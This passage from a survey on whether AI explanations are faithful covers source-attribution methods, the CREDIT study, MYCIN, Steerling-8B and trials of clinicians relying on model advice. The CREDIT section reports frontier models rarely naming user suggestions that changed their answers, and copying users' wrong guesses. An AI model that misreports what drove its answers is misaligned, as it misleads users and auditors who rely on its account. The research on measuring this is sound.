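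Simulatability is a limited test of faithfulness, because an observer who mistakenly thought that Claude adds by carrying the 1 would still correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. The results of Mayne and colleagues are a good reason to read a model's explanations to anticipate its behaviour. They give much weaker support for relying on those explanations to establish whether a particular factor affected a particular decision, as an auditor might need to. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average gain may give too little assurance where safety is at stake, and that they tested models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

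### Training models to name the words that mattered

Another test changes the part of the input that the explanation names as important. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two older models, versions of Tulu-2, to classify a text and name the one word that mattered most. They replaced that word with a marker and counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed. The test resembles comprehensiveness but counts only changes of label.

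By this measure, 12.0% of the smaller model's explanations were faithful on a sentiment dataset. Doi and colleagues then found the word in each training text whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's own label, and fine-tuned the model to name that word. The share of faithful explanations rose to 30.0%. Training on the correct labels instead left it almost unchanged, at 12.6%.

Removing even the words the researchers selected for training changed the label in only 34.2% of the texts they checked. In the other texts, the remaining words were enough to keep the label, just as the loan applicant's risk stays at 70% whichever single feature the lender removes. A low score therefore does not show that the model named the wrong word, and the trained model probably came close to the highest score possible for one-word explanations. Training a model on one style of explanation also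 improved its explanations in other styles. For example, a model that learned to name the important word became better at rewriting the text to change its own label.

### Support and dependence

Language models often work with sources, such as retrieved documents, search results or a remark from the user, and may cite them. A citation can mean that the source supports the answer, or that the model would have answered differently without it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia:

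| | The answer depended on the source | The answer did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the answer | A passage names Canberra, and without it the model answers "Sydney" | A passage names Canberra, and the model answers "Canberra" with or without it |
| The source does not support the answer | The user guesses Sydney, and the model changes its answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney" | The model ignores a passage about wool exports |

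Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, point out that research on citations usually checks whether the cited sources support the answer. A model can do well on such checks by citing every relevant source, whether or not its answer depended on them. A supporting source is enough for a reader who wants to verify a claim, but a user who asks a model to check a guess needs to know whether the answer depended on the guess. The model's agreement is independent evidence if the model would have given the same answer without the guess, but adds nothing if the model only copied it.

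### Removing sources at random

*ContextCite*, a method for measuring dependence, applies the idea behind LIME to the text in a model's prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Divide the prompt's context into sources, such as sentences.
2. Make random copies of the context, each with some sources missing.
3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would give its original response, and convert it to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)].
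4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present. A source's score is its weight.

The fit uses Lasso regression, which pushes small weights to zero, leaving a short list of sources. *ContextCite* (2024) counts a source as relevant to a statement if removing it changes the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. Usually only a few sources matter, so a small number of altered copies is enough to fit the linear model well.

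Random removal also handles repeated information better than removing one source at a time. Suppose two passages name Canberra, and the model gives that answer with 98% probability if it has either passage and 50% if it has neither. Removing one passage leaves the probability at 98%, so each gets a score of 0. If all four combinations of the passages count equally, the linear fit gives each a weight of about 1.9 (before Lasso shrinks it), which is half of the total rise in log-odds. As with the loan applicant, both results are correct but measure different things.

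The main drawback is the computation required. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that every new example needs its own linear model, which requires several extra runs of the language model. *AttriBoT* tries to reduce this computation by substituting a smaller model, but finds that smaller substitutes give less faithful scores.

### CREDIT

It would be much simpler if the model could report which sources its answer depended on. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models do this. They gave each model a question together with a source that pointed to a particular answer, and told it to end its response with a line naming any information that its answer depended on, or "none". To check the line, they removed the source and asked the question four more times:

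- If the original answer matched the source's, and at most one of the four new answers did, the answer depended on the source.
- If the original answer did not match the source's, or at least three of the new ones did, it did not.
- They left out the other cases.

For example, if a user suggests Canberra and the model answers "Canberra" in all four runs without the suggestion, the correct line is "none", even though the suggestion supports the answer. If the user suggests Sydney and the model answers "Sydney", but it answers "Canberra" in all four runs without the suggestion, the line should name the suggestion.

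They measured the results by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of dependent answers whose line names the source + share of other answers whose line does not)

A model that always names the source scores 0.50, as does one that never does. On 1,708 questions with user suggestions, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The results for five of them, and for the small open model Qwen3-8B on the same questions, were:

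| Model | Named the suggestion when the answer depended on it | Named it when the answer did not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

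Most models seldom named a suggestion that had changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini named most suggestions whether or not they had changed its answer. The frontier models rarely changed their answers to match wrong suggestions, so their figures in the first column are based on only 126 to 396 cases each. The kind of source also affected how often a model named it. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 8% of the user suggestions that its answers depended on, but 92% of the answer keys placed in its system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model.

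CREDIT is the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose. It takes the model's own responses, keeps the reasoning and the answer, and replaces only the final line with what the removal test found. Fine-tuning on these corrected responses needs no human labels. On a separate test set of 105 questions, it raised the balanced accuracy of four open models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
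| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 |

These scores should be compared with those of a trivial rule that names the suggestion as the reason whenever the answer matches it. The rule scores 0.76 to 0.89, because a model seldom arrives at the user's wrong answer by itself, but it gives users no information they can't already see. The harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, and the rule scores 0.50 on it. On this test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82, so the trained models learned something beyond matching.

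Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its thinking text, using the same examples, but this did not improve the final answer. After training, balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the thinking text and 0.50 in the final answer. Young found a similar gap in models without this training.

CREDIT training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI, and its benefits extended only partly to other kinds of source. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy also rose on two kinds absent from training, from 0.51 to 0.75 for metadata attached to the question and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be experts. It barely changed for notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). Training on user suggestions alone lowered accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to name either a user suggestion or no source at all. When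 a prompt contained two sources that supported different answers, the CREDIT models scored 0.75 to 0.79.

The removal test counts a source only if removing it changes the answer, so it misses sources that strengthen an answer internally without changing it. A final line of "None" therefore means only that the model would probably have given the same answer without the source. It does not show that the answer is right, or where the model learned it, which training data attribution tries to find. In high-stakes settings, Zhou and colleagues advise rerunning the model without each source instead of relying on the line alone.

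## Systems that report features, data and confidence together

A language model can give reasons, cite sources and state its confidence, but it writes all three as text, and its answer need not depend on any of them. Other systems take their reports from the calculation that produced the answer. MYCIN, an early example from the 1970s, could show the reasons for its conclusions and how certain they were.

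### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

MYCIN advised doctors on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University built it from several hundred if-then rules, which they wrote with specialists in infectious disease. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-positive (a result of a standard stain), round and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true.

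If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainty factors a and b, MYCIN combined them:

certainty = a + b(1 − a)

A second rule with a factor of 0.4 would therefore raise the certainty of streptococcus from 0.7 to 0.82. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had applied, or ask why it needed a particular fact and see the rule it was trying to apply.

These answers were faithful because they recorded the calculation. MYCIN had no other way to reach its conclusions, so deleting the second rule would lower the certainty to exactly 0.7. However, the record did not determine how much credit each rule should get. Deleting only the first rule would lower the certainty by 0.42, and deleting only the second would lower it by 0.12. These reductions add up to 0.54, not the total certainty of 0.82. MYCIN avoided this problem by showing the rules without dividing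 the total among them.

William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, found that the system did not record the reasons for many of its rules. For example, it advised against giving tetracycline to young children but did not record that the drug stains growing teeth. The certainty factors were specialists' judgements about the strength of evidence, so a certainty of 0.82 did not mean that MYCIN was right 82% of the time. MYCIN also had no training data to cite, because its knowledge came directly from people.

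In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's faculty. A program with a faithful record of its reasoning could therefore match experts on a narrow problem. But people have to write the rules for such a program, and nobody has managed to do that for recognising a bird or continuing a sentence.

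### NIST's four principles

NIST (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed four principles for explainable AI systems:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes.
- Meaningful: individual users can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanations correctly reflect the process that generated the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

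Explanation accuracy is the same as faithfulness, and a system can have it while giving wrong answers. The principle of knowledge limits requires a system to withhold answers it cannot give reliably, not just report its confidence. A plant app, for example, should not name a species for a photograph of a dog or of a leaf too blurred to identify. A low softmax probability may indicate that the leaf is blurred, but detecting the dog requires a score such as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors' credibility. The principle also depends on calibration, because a rule to answer only above 80% confidence is of little use if answers at that level are right half the time.

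### Steerling-8B and its definition of faithfulness

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, is an attempt to build such reports into a much larger system. Guide Labs announced the model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and promised that it could trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, published the full method in August. Julius Adebayo, who helped devise the scrambling test for saliency maps, supervised the project.

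Madsen and colleagues require a faithful attribution to predict correctly how the logit will change, which they call agreement, and the model to have been trained for that kind of change, which they call validity. They call a model inherently interpretable if it also meets three conditions. The parts that the explanation names must help produce the output, their descriptions must be correct, and they must account for at least a stated share of the prediction. The guarantee applies only to the reports that the developers specify, and most of the network can remain opaque.

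### Masked words as the baseline

Most language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, but Steerling learns to restore tokens that have been replaced by a marker. The marker replaces anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the tokens in a training passage. Because it appears throughout training, it can serve as the baseline for a missing word. Madsen and colleagues masked the user's messages as well as the replies when they fine-tuned Steerling to follow instructions, which preserved this property. LLaDA's developers masked only the replies when fine-tuning their similar model.

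The marker indicates that a word is unknown, which is not quite the same as the word being absent. If a prompt mentions a poodle and later "the dog", masking "dog" will change little, because the model can infer it. A low score may therefore mean only that the model could infer the word from the rest of the prompt.

The scores that Steerling displays also depart from their definition. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the fall in the logit when the marker replaces the word, but they compute it with integrated gradients, along a line from the marker to the word. The model trained only on the two ends of this line, although they describe the whole line as a path of states on which it trained. It never trained on a blend of 40% marker and 60% "poodle", for example. Integrated gradients can also give a different result from masking. If either of two words is enough to support the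 output, masking one changes nothing, while integrated gradients can credit both, as it did for the loan applicant. Masking each word in turn would check the scores directly, but none of the four measures that Madsen and colleagues use to track interpretability tests them.

### Splitting a logit into concepts

Steerling's most distinctive part is a layer of concepts just before the output. The layer builds on concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These models first predict human-labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. A user can correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes.

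No list of labelled concepts covers everything in language, so Steerling adds two more channels. It divides the network's final hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the text at one position, into three parts:

h = k + u + r

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of learned directions for 33,732 named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training, and r is the residual. A token's logit ℓ is a linear function of h, so it divides in the same way:

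ℓ = k·W + u·W + r·W

W is the token's row of output weights. If the logit for "scan" is 12, named concepts such as medical imaging might contribute 5, unnamed concepts 6 and the residual 1. After the later stages of training, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, so a reader has at most 160 concept contributions to check.

As in PRISM, the split is exact by construction, so Madsen and colleagues also measure how much the concepts contribute:

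concept contribution = (|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |r·W|)

In the "scan" example this is 11/12, or 92%. Steerling's average is 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% after. These figures count named and unnamed concepts together, so a model whose named concepts contributed nothing could score just as well. They show that the residual is fairly small, but they don't measure how much of a prediction a reader can put into words.

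One experiment tested whether a model needs the residual to learn, and another tested how much a trained model still relies on it. When Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 31%, against 36% for the same model with one. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Steerling had been trained with the residual randomly dropped some of the time, so it had learned to work without it.

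### What a concept's label leaves out

To name the concepts, the developers first had a language model tag 44 million short passages with about 500 million words and phrases. They grouped these tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters, merged near-duplicates and had a language model name the rest. They then trained a separate model to label the whole training corpus with these concepts, and trained Steerling to activate each concept in the passages with its label.

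To test the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of a concept's passages and asked how well several candidate names fitted those words, without saying who had written each name. On a scale of 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of closely related concepts, included as decoys, averaged 2.72 or less. The scores cover only 34 concepts. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, participants rated the words as too incoherent to name in 17% of responses.

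This study shows that the names fit the labelled text, but not that Steerling's internal version of a concept contains only what its name describes. Researchers call the presence of other information concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The split would still be exact, and removing the concept would have exactly the predicted effect on the logit, but a reader would misunderstand what had influenced the output.

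Leakage is possible because an activation is a number rather than a yes or no. If a lender's model has a concept called "unstable finances" whose activation is 0.80 for men and 0.84 for women with identical finances, the next step can use the 0.04 difference. Training encourages this whenever the extra information improves predictions. Steerling's developers counter it by feeding the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the model's own activations, always at the start of training and half the time later on. In a small model, using only the model's own activations throughout the main training run made the concepts match their names much less well. A language model that compared each name with the tokens its concept most promotes rated the match about 2.6 out of 5 on average, instead of 3.7.

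Another safeguard penalises overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. The penalty (lower is better) was 1.91 after the main training run, 1.55 after a further stage of training and 2.86 after instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues mistakenly describe the last change as a decrease, though they correctly conclude that the overlap grew. More of the information in the instruction-tuned version's named concepts therefore also exists in unnamed ones, so suppressing a named concept may not remove that information. The penalty also measures only linear overlap between the two groups, so it would not detect gender information within the "sports" concept.

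### Correcting the model through its concepts

If the named concepts drive the output, changing them should change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on the February release of Steerling with 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. Steerling detected 47 of the 132 hazardous cases that doctors had written.

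| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set hazard-related concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. They suggest that the concept layer contributes almost nothing, since 99.92% of its activations were close to zero.

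That explanation doesn't follow, because a model that uses at most 32 of 33,732 named concepts leaves 99.9% of them inactive by design. The task was also poorly suited to finding meaningful effects. Across all 400 cases, Steerling flagged 35% of the hazardous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. It could barely tell them apart, so it may have had no usable representation of hazard for the concepts to reflect. The result is still a reasonable warning that knowing which named concepts go with an error may not be enough to fix it by overwriting them.

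Madsen and colleagues steer the model differently, by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state at several earlier layers. They also gave Steerling extra training to respond to it. Before that training, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any strength. Afterwards, steered text scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on the earlier version. Steering therefore gives control over the concept but makes the text somewhat less fluent. It does not test the explanations, though, because it acts on layers before the split, and the split accounts only for the final step.

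### Retrieving similar training text

Steerling reports data by searching an index of about 11 billion training passages for the ones most similar to a piece of its output. Madsen and colleagues call this a scalable proxy for influence, because estimating influence would require an inverse Hessian, which they consider intractable at this size.

Their own definition requires passages that the model itself represents as similar to its output. They point out that using the same network to make the predictions and represent the passages guarantees this. But the representations in the index come from a different model, a text embedder based on Qwen3. Steerling's representations contain 4,096 numbers and those in the index contain 1,024, so a small network converts one into the other.

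The developers trained the translator to output what the embedding model would compute for the same text. The better it does this, the closer the results come to those of an ordinary search that feeds Steerling's output to the embedding model without using Steerling's internal state. The only retrieval accuracy they report is for the index. When they searched for 1,000 passages already in it, the passage itself was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. The retrieved texts can help a user check a claim, but they are weak evidence of how Steerling represents that claim and no evidence that Steerling learned it from them.

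### The cost in parameters and accuracy

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. If the list of concepts is fixed, the layer grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the network grows with the square of that length. The layer would therefore make up about 89% of a model whose other parts had 10 million parameters, but less than 1% of the largest models.

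To measure the effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained families of models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computation, and concluded that the cost does not grow with scale. They did not train a model of Steerling's full size without the layer. At that size, the evidence is a comparison with other developers' models, here averaged over seven benchmarks for the base versions and six for the instruction-tuned ones:

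| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10% of the other models. That is roughly right for the base version, which is 6 points (11%) below the other models' average, but the instruction-tuned version is 12 points (26%) below. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the table cannot show how much of either gap is due to the concept layer. The other models also date from 2023 to 2025 and are far behind current leading systems.

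### No report of confidence

Madsen and colleagues begin with three questions a user might ask about an output: what in the input mattered, which topics were responsible, and where the output comes from. These questions don't include whether the output is likely to be right. Steerling computes a probability for each token, and when it generates text it first fills in the blank where its confidence is highest. But its developers don't describe a confidence display or a test of calibration.

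Clarity, the chat platform that Guide Labs launched in June 2026 with an instruction-tuned Steerling, also doesn't report confidence. Its explanations panel shows concepts and similar training text, and the company listed input attribution as a future feature. A user could see that a reply about African animals drew on a wildlife concept, but not whether the model was 95% or 40% sure of it. Clarity explains its replies, but has no stated way of recognising its limits, which NIST's principles also call for. MYCIN did attach a number to its conclusions to express confidence, though the number was uncalibrated.

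### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for built-in explanation concerns much simpler models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and users cannot know in advance which inputs those are. For decisions such as whether to release a prisoner, she wanted developers to use models that people can follow directly.

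Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm found a rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On records from Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Like MYCIN's rules, it needs no separate explanation, and a defendant could check it by hand.

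Rudin called it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least for data whose features already mean something, such as criminal records, although Madsen and colleagues cite her paper for the concern that they are. Her argument is less persuasive for photographs and text, where nobody has found a short list of rules that works. Rudin herself helped design ProtoPNet, which keeps a deep network and adds prototypes at the end.

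That compromise makes "interpretable" a weaker guarantee. A reader can follow every step of the CORELS rule from the person's record to the prediction, but only the last step in Steerling and PRISM. Even in that step, a concept's name may not fully describe the concept because of leakage. Larger built-in explanations are also harder to use, since few people will read 160 contributions for every token.

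Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation is strongest when the explanation stands in for the whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly right. For example, when occlusion shows that removing the loan applicant's missed payment would leave the risk at 70%, this describes almost nothing of the model, but it is true and anyone who can run the model can check it.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

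Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of the models a developer could have built. Suppose that in a lender's records, every applicant with a new account also has high debt, and nobody else does. Model A uses only debt and model B uses only the new account. They make the same predictions for every past applicant, so they are equally accurate on those records. For a new applicant with both features, a faithful explanation attributes all 60 points to the debt under A and to the new account under B. If the applicant pays off the debt, the predicted risk falls to 10% under A and stays at 70% under B.

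A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. These sets are often large. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which models with nearly identical accuracy assigned opposite signs to the same feature, and other work in which advice for changing one model's decision failed on an equally good model.

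Madsen and colleagues propose fixing the form of the explanation before training. Every version of Steerling would use the same named concepts, the same marker for a missing word and the same way of splitting a logit, so the explanations of different versions would at least be comparable. Two versions could still give the same concept very different weights for the same output, and each would develop its own unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues base their argument on the design and do not compare the explanations of separately trained models.

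Rudin sees an advantage here, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is probably among them and the developer can choose it. A refused applicant needs an explanation of the model the lender actually used, whatever other models would have relied on. But nobody can learn from that explanation whether debt or new accounts lead to default, because models A and B fit the records equally well. The lender also needs to justify its choice between A and B, because that choice determines which applicants can improve their chances by paying off their debts.

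## What people do with these reports

A loan officer, doctor or judge may receive a model's prediction with an explanation and a confidence score, and then has to decide whether to follow the prediction. Appropriate reliance means following the prediction when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

### Why the system's own accuracy matters

For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy of a person working with a system is

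accuracy = p · F + (1 − p) · (1 − W)

Here p is the system's own accuracy, F is the share of its right predictions that the person follows, and W is the share of its wrong predictions that the person follows. Suppose the system is right 87% of the time:

| Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Accuracy of person and system together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 72% |
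| 100% | 100% | 87% |
| 95% | 40% | 90% |

Someone who moves from the first row to the second gains 15 points without getting better at spotting errors, and would gain more by accepting everything. Researchers who only compare people with and without the system can therefore mistake blind trust for good judgement. A person working with the system does better than the system alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce.

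*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term complementary performance for when a person and a system do better together than either does alone. It compiles eight earlier studies of explanations, and in every one the system alone did better than the pair. When people judged the nutritional content of food, for example, they were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with the system, but the system alone was right 75% of the time.

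Some experiments cannot measure whether people overrule a system when its advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the system's advice was correct, so participants could only gain by following it.

When a study finds that explanations don't help people, the result is evidence about faithful explanations only if the ones it tested described the model accurately. Even then, people may have been unable to interpret them or may not have known enough about the task to judge the model's reasons.

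### Highlights, examples and stated accuracy

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The system was a linear classifier. Each group of 80 people judged 20 reviews each with a different display:

| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
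| Prediction and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the system is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| System alone | 87.0% |

Highlights without a prediction helped only slightly. When participants saw both, they followed 78.7% of the predictions. By the formula above, that rate and their 72.5% accuracy mean they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. They were more willing to accept the system's answer but could barely tell when it was wrong. Even highlighting random words made people follow the system significantly more often than showing the prediction alone.

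The real highlights were faithful, because their darkness showed the size of each word's weight in the classifier. But they did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", so a reader had little basis for disagreeing with the model. The classifier did not use the similar reviews in its calculation.

People also misread statements about accuracy. When Lai and Tan falsely described the system as 50% accurate, participants still followed its predictions more than those who saw no accuracy figure. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed this effect.

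### Confidence scores against feature explanations

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied a task on which people and the system were closer in ability. Participants predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right 65% of the time alone, and the system was right 75%.

In the first experiment, 72 people worked with the system, either with or without seeing its confidence scores, which the researchers had checked for calibration. People who saw the scores switched to the system's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched about equally often at every confidence level. Yet the scores did not improve final accuracy. People were less accurate than the system even when it was unsure, so overruling it in those cases seldom helped.

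In the second experiment, nine people saw Shapley values, drawn as coloured bars, instead of confidence scores. They switched no more selectively than people who saw neither, and their accuracy did not improve. With only nine people, the experiment could detect only large effects. The bars for and against a high income nearly cancel when the model is unsure, but users had to add them up themselves to see this. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used Shapley values as an established method and did not design the experiment to test whether the values were faithful to the model.

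Bansal and colleagues ran a larger comparison, recruiting 1,626 online workers. The tasks were to judge whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and to answer questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). They chose examples on which the system was about as accurate as people. For beer reviews, the results were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
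| System alone | 84% |
| People with the prediction and its confidence | 89% |
| People with the prediction, its confidence and highlighted words | 88% |

Every assisted group did better than either unassisted people or the system alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the confidence score never improved performance significantly. The score was already a good guide to errors, since seven of the system's eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews fell in the half where it was less confident.

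Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the predicted answer raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. On the book reviews, accuracy rose by 5 points even when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves. Bansal and colleagues also added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

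Bansal and colleagues chose LIME, applied to a particular classifier, because human judges preferred that combination, which is a measure of plausibility. One of the researchers wrote the "expert" explanations, including all those for the LSAT, as arguments for each answer rather than as accounts of what the system had computed. The experiment therefore did not test whether faithful explanations would help. It is good evidence that plausible ones can persuade people to accept errors, the danger Jacovi and Goldberg described with their imagined judge.

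### Tasks that people know something about

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much the reader already knows. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 to predict which trees grew in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about trees.

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand a model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it appropriately. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer. The answer came with either no explanation or one of four kinds: how important each feature is to the model overall, how much each feature contributed to this prediction, similar cases, or a change to the input that would reverse the prediction.

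Many of the explanations met none of the three aims on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of them, while counterfactual explanations did not seem to help people trust the model appropriately. This fits the hotel review results, since someone who does not know what a fake review looks like cannot judge whether the highlighted words are good evidence.

### Trials with clinicians

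Clinicians know their subject, so they should be better placed to reject a bad reason. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked alone, and three groups had advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

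| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over the control group | Wrong diagnoses followed, where the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

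Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer. Part of the gain may come from better advice, since the step-by-step prompt also produced more correct diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases on which all the formats were equally right or wrong. They graded the explanations for medical correctness, not for whether GPT-4's written steps described how it had reached its answer.

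Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested directly whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, and about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas the model had relied on. Their accuracy without any model was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

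| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect, but it gives no good reason to rely on one.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had built in this bias, so they knew what the model's heat maps ought to show, much as in the tests that plant a right answer. The maps did expose the bias by highlighting bone, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

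Readers may therefore fail to draw the right conclusion even from a faithful explanation. A highlighted collarbone shows where the model found its evidence, but not that it was estimating the patient's age. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Clinicians trained to look for shortcuts might do better, but the trial did not test that.

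With ordinary models, heat maps seem to add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last gain was not statistically significant.

Doctors can rely on a system appropriately. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists judged 504 videos of colon lesions with and without a system's advice. The advice influenced them more when it was right than when it was wrong, and doctors with the advice outperformed both doctors without it and the system alone. The researchers attribute this to the doctors weighing, in each case, their own reliability against the system's.

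### Pooling the experiments

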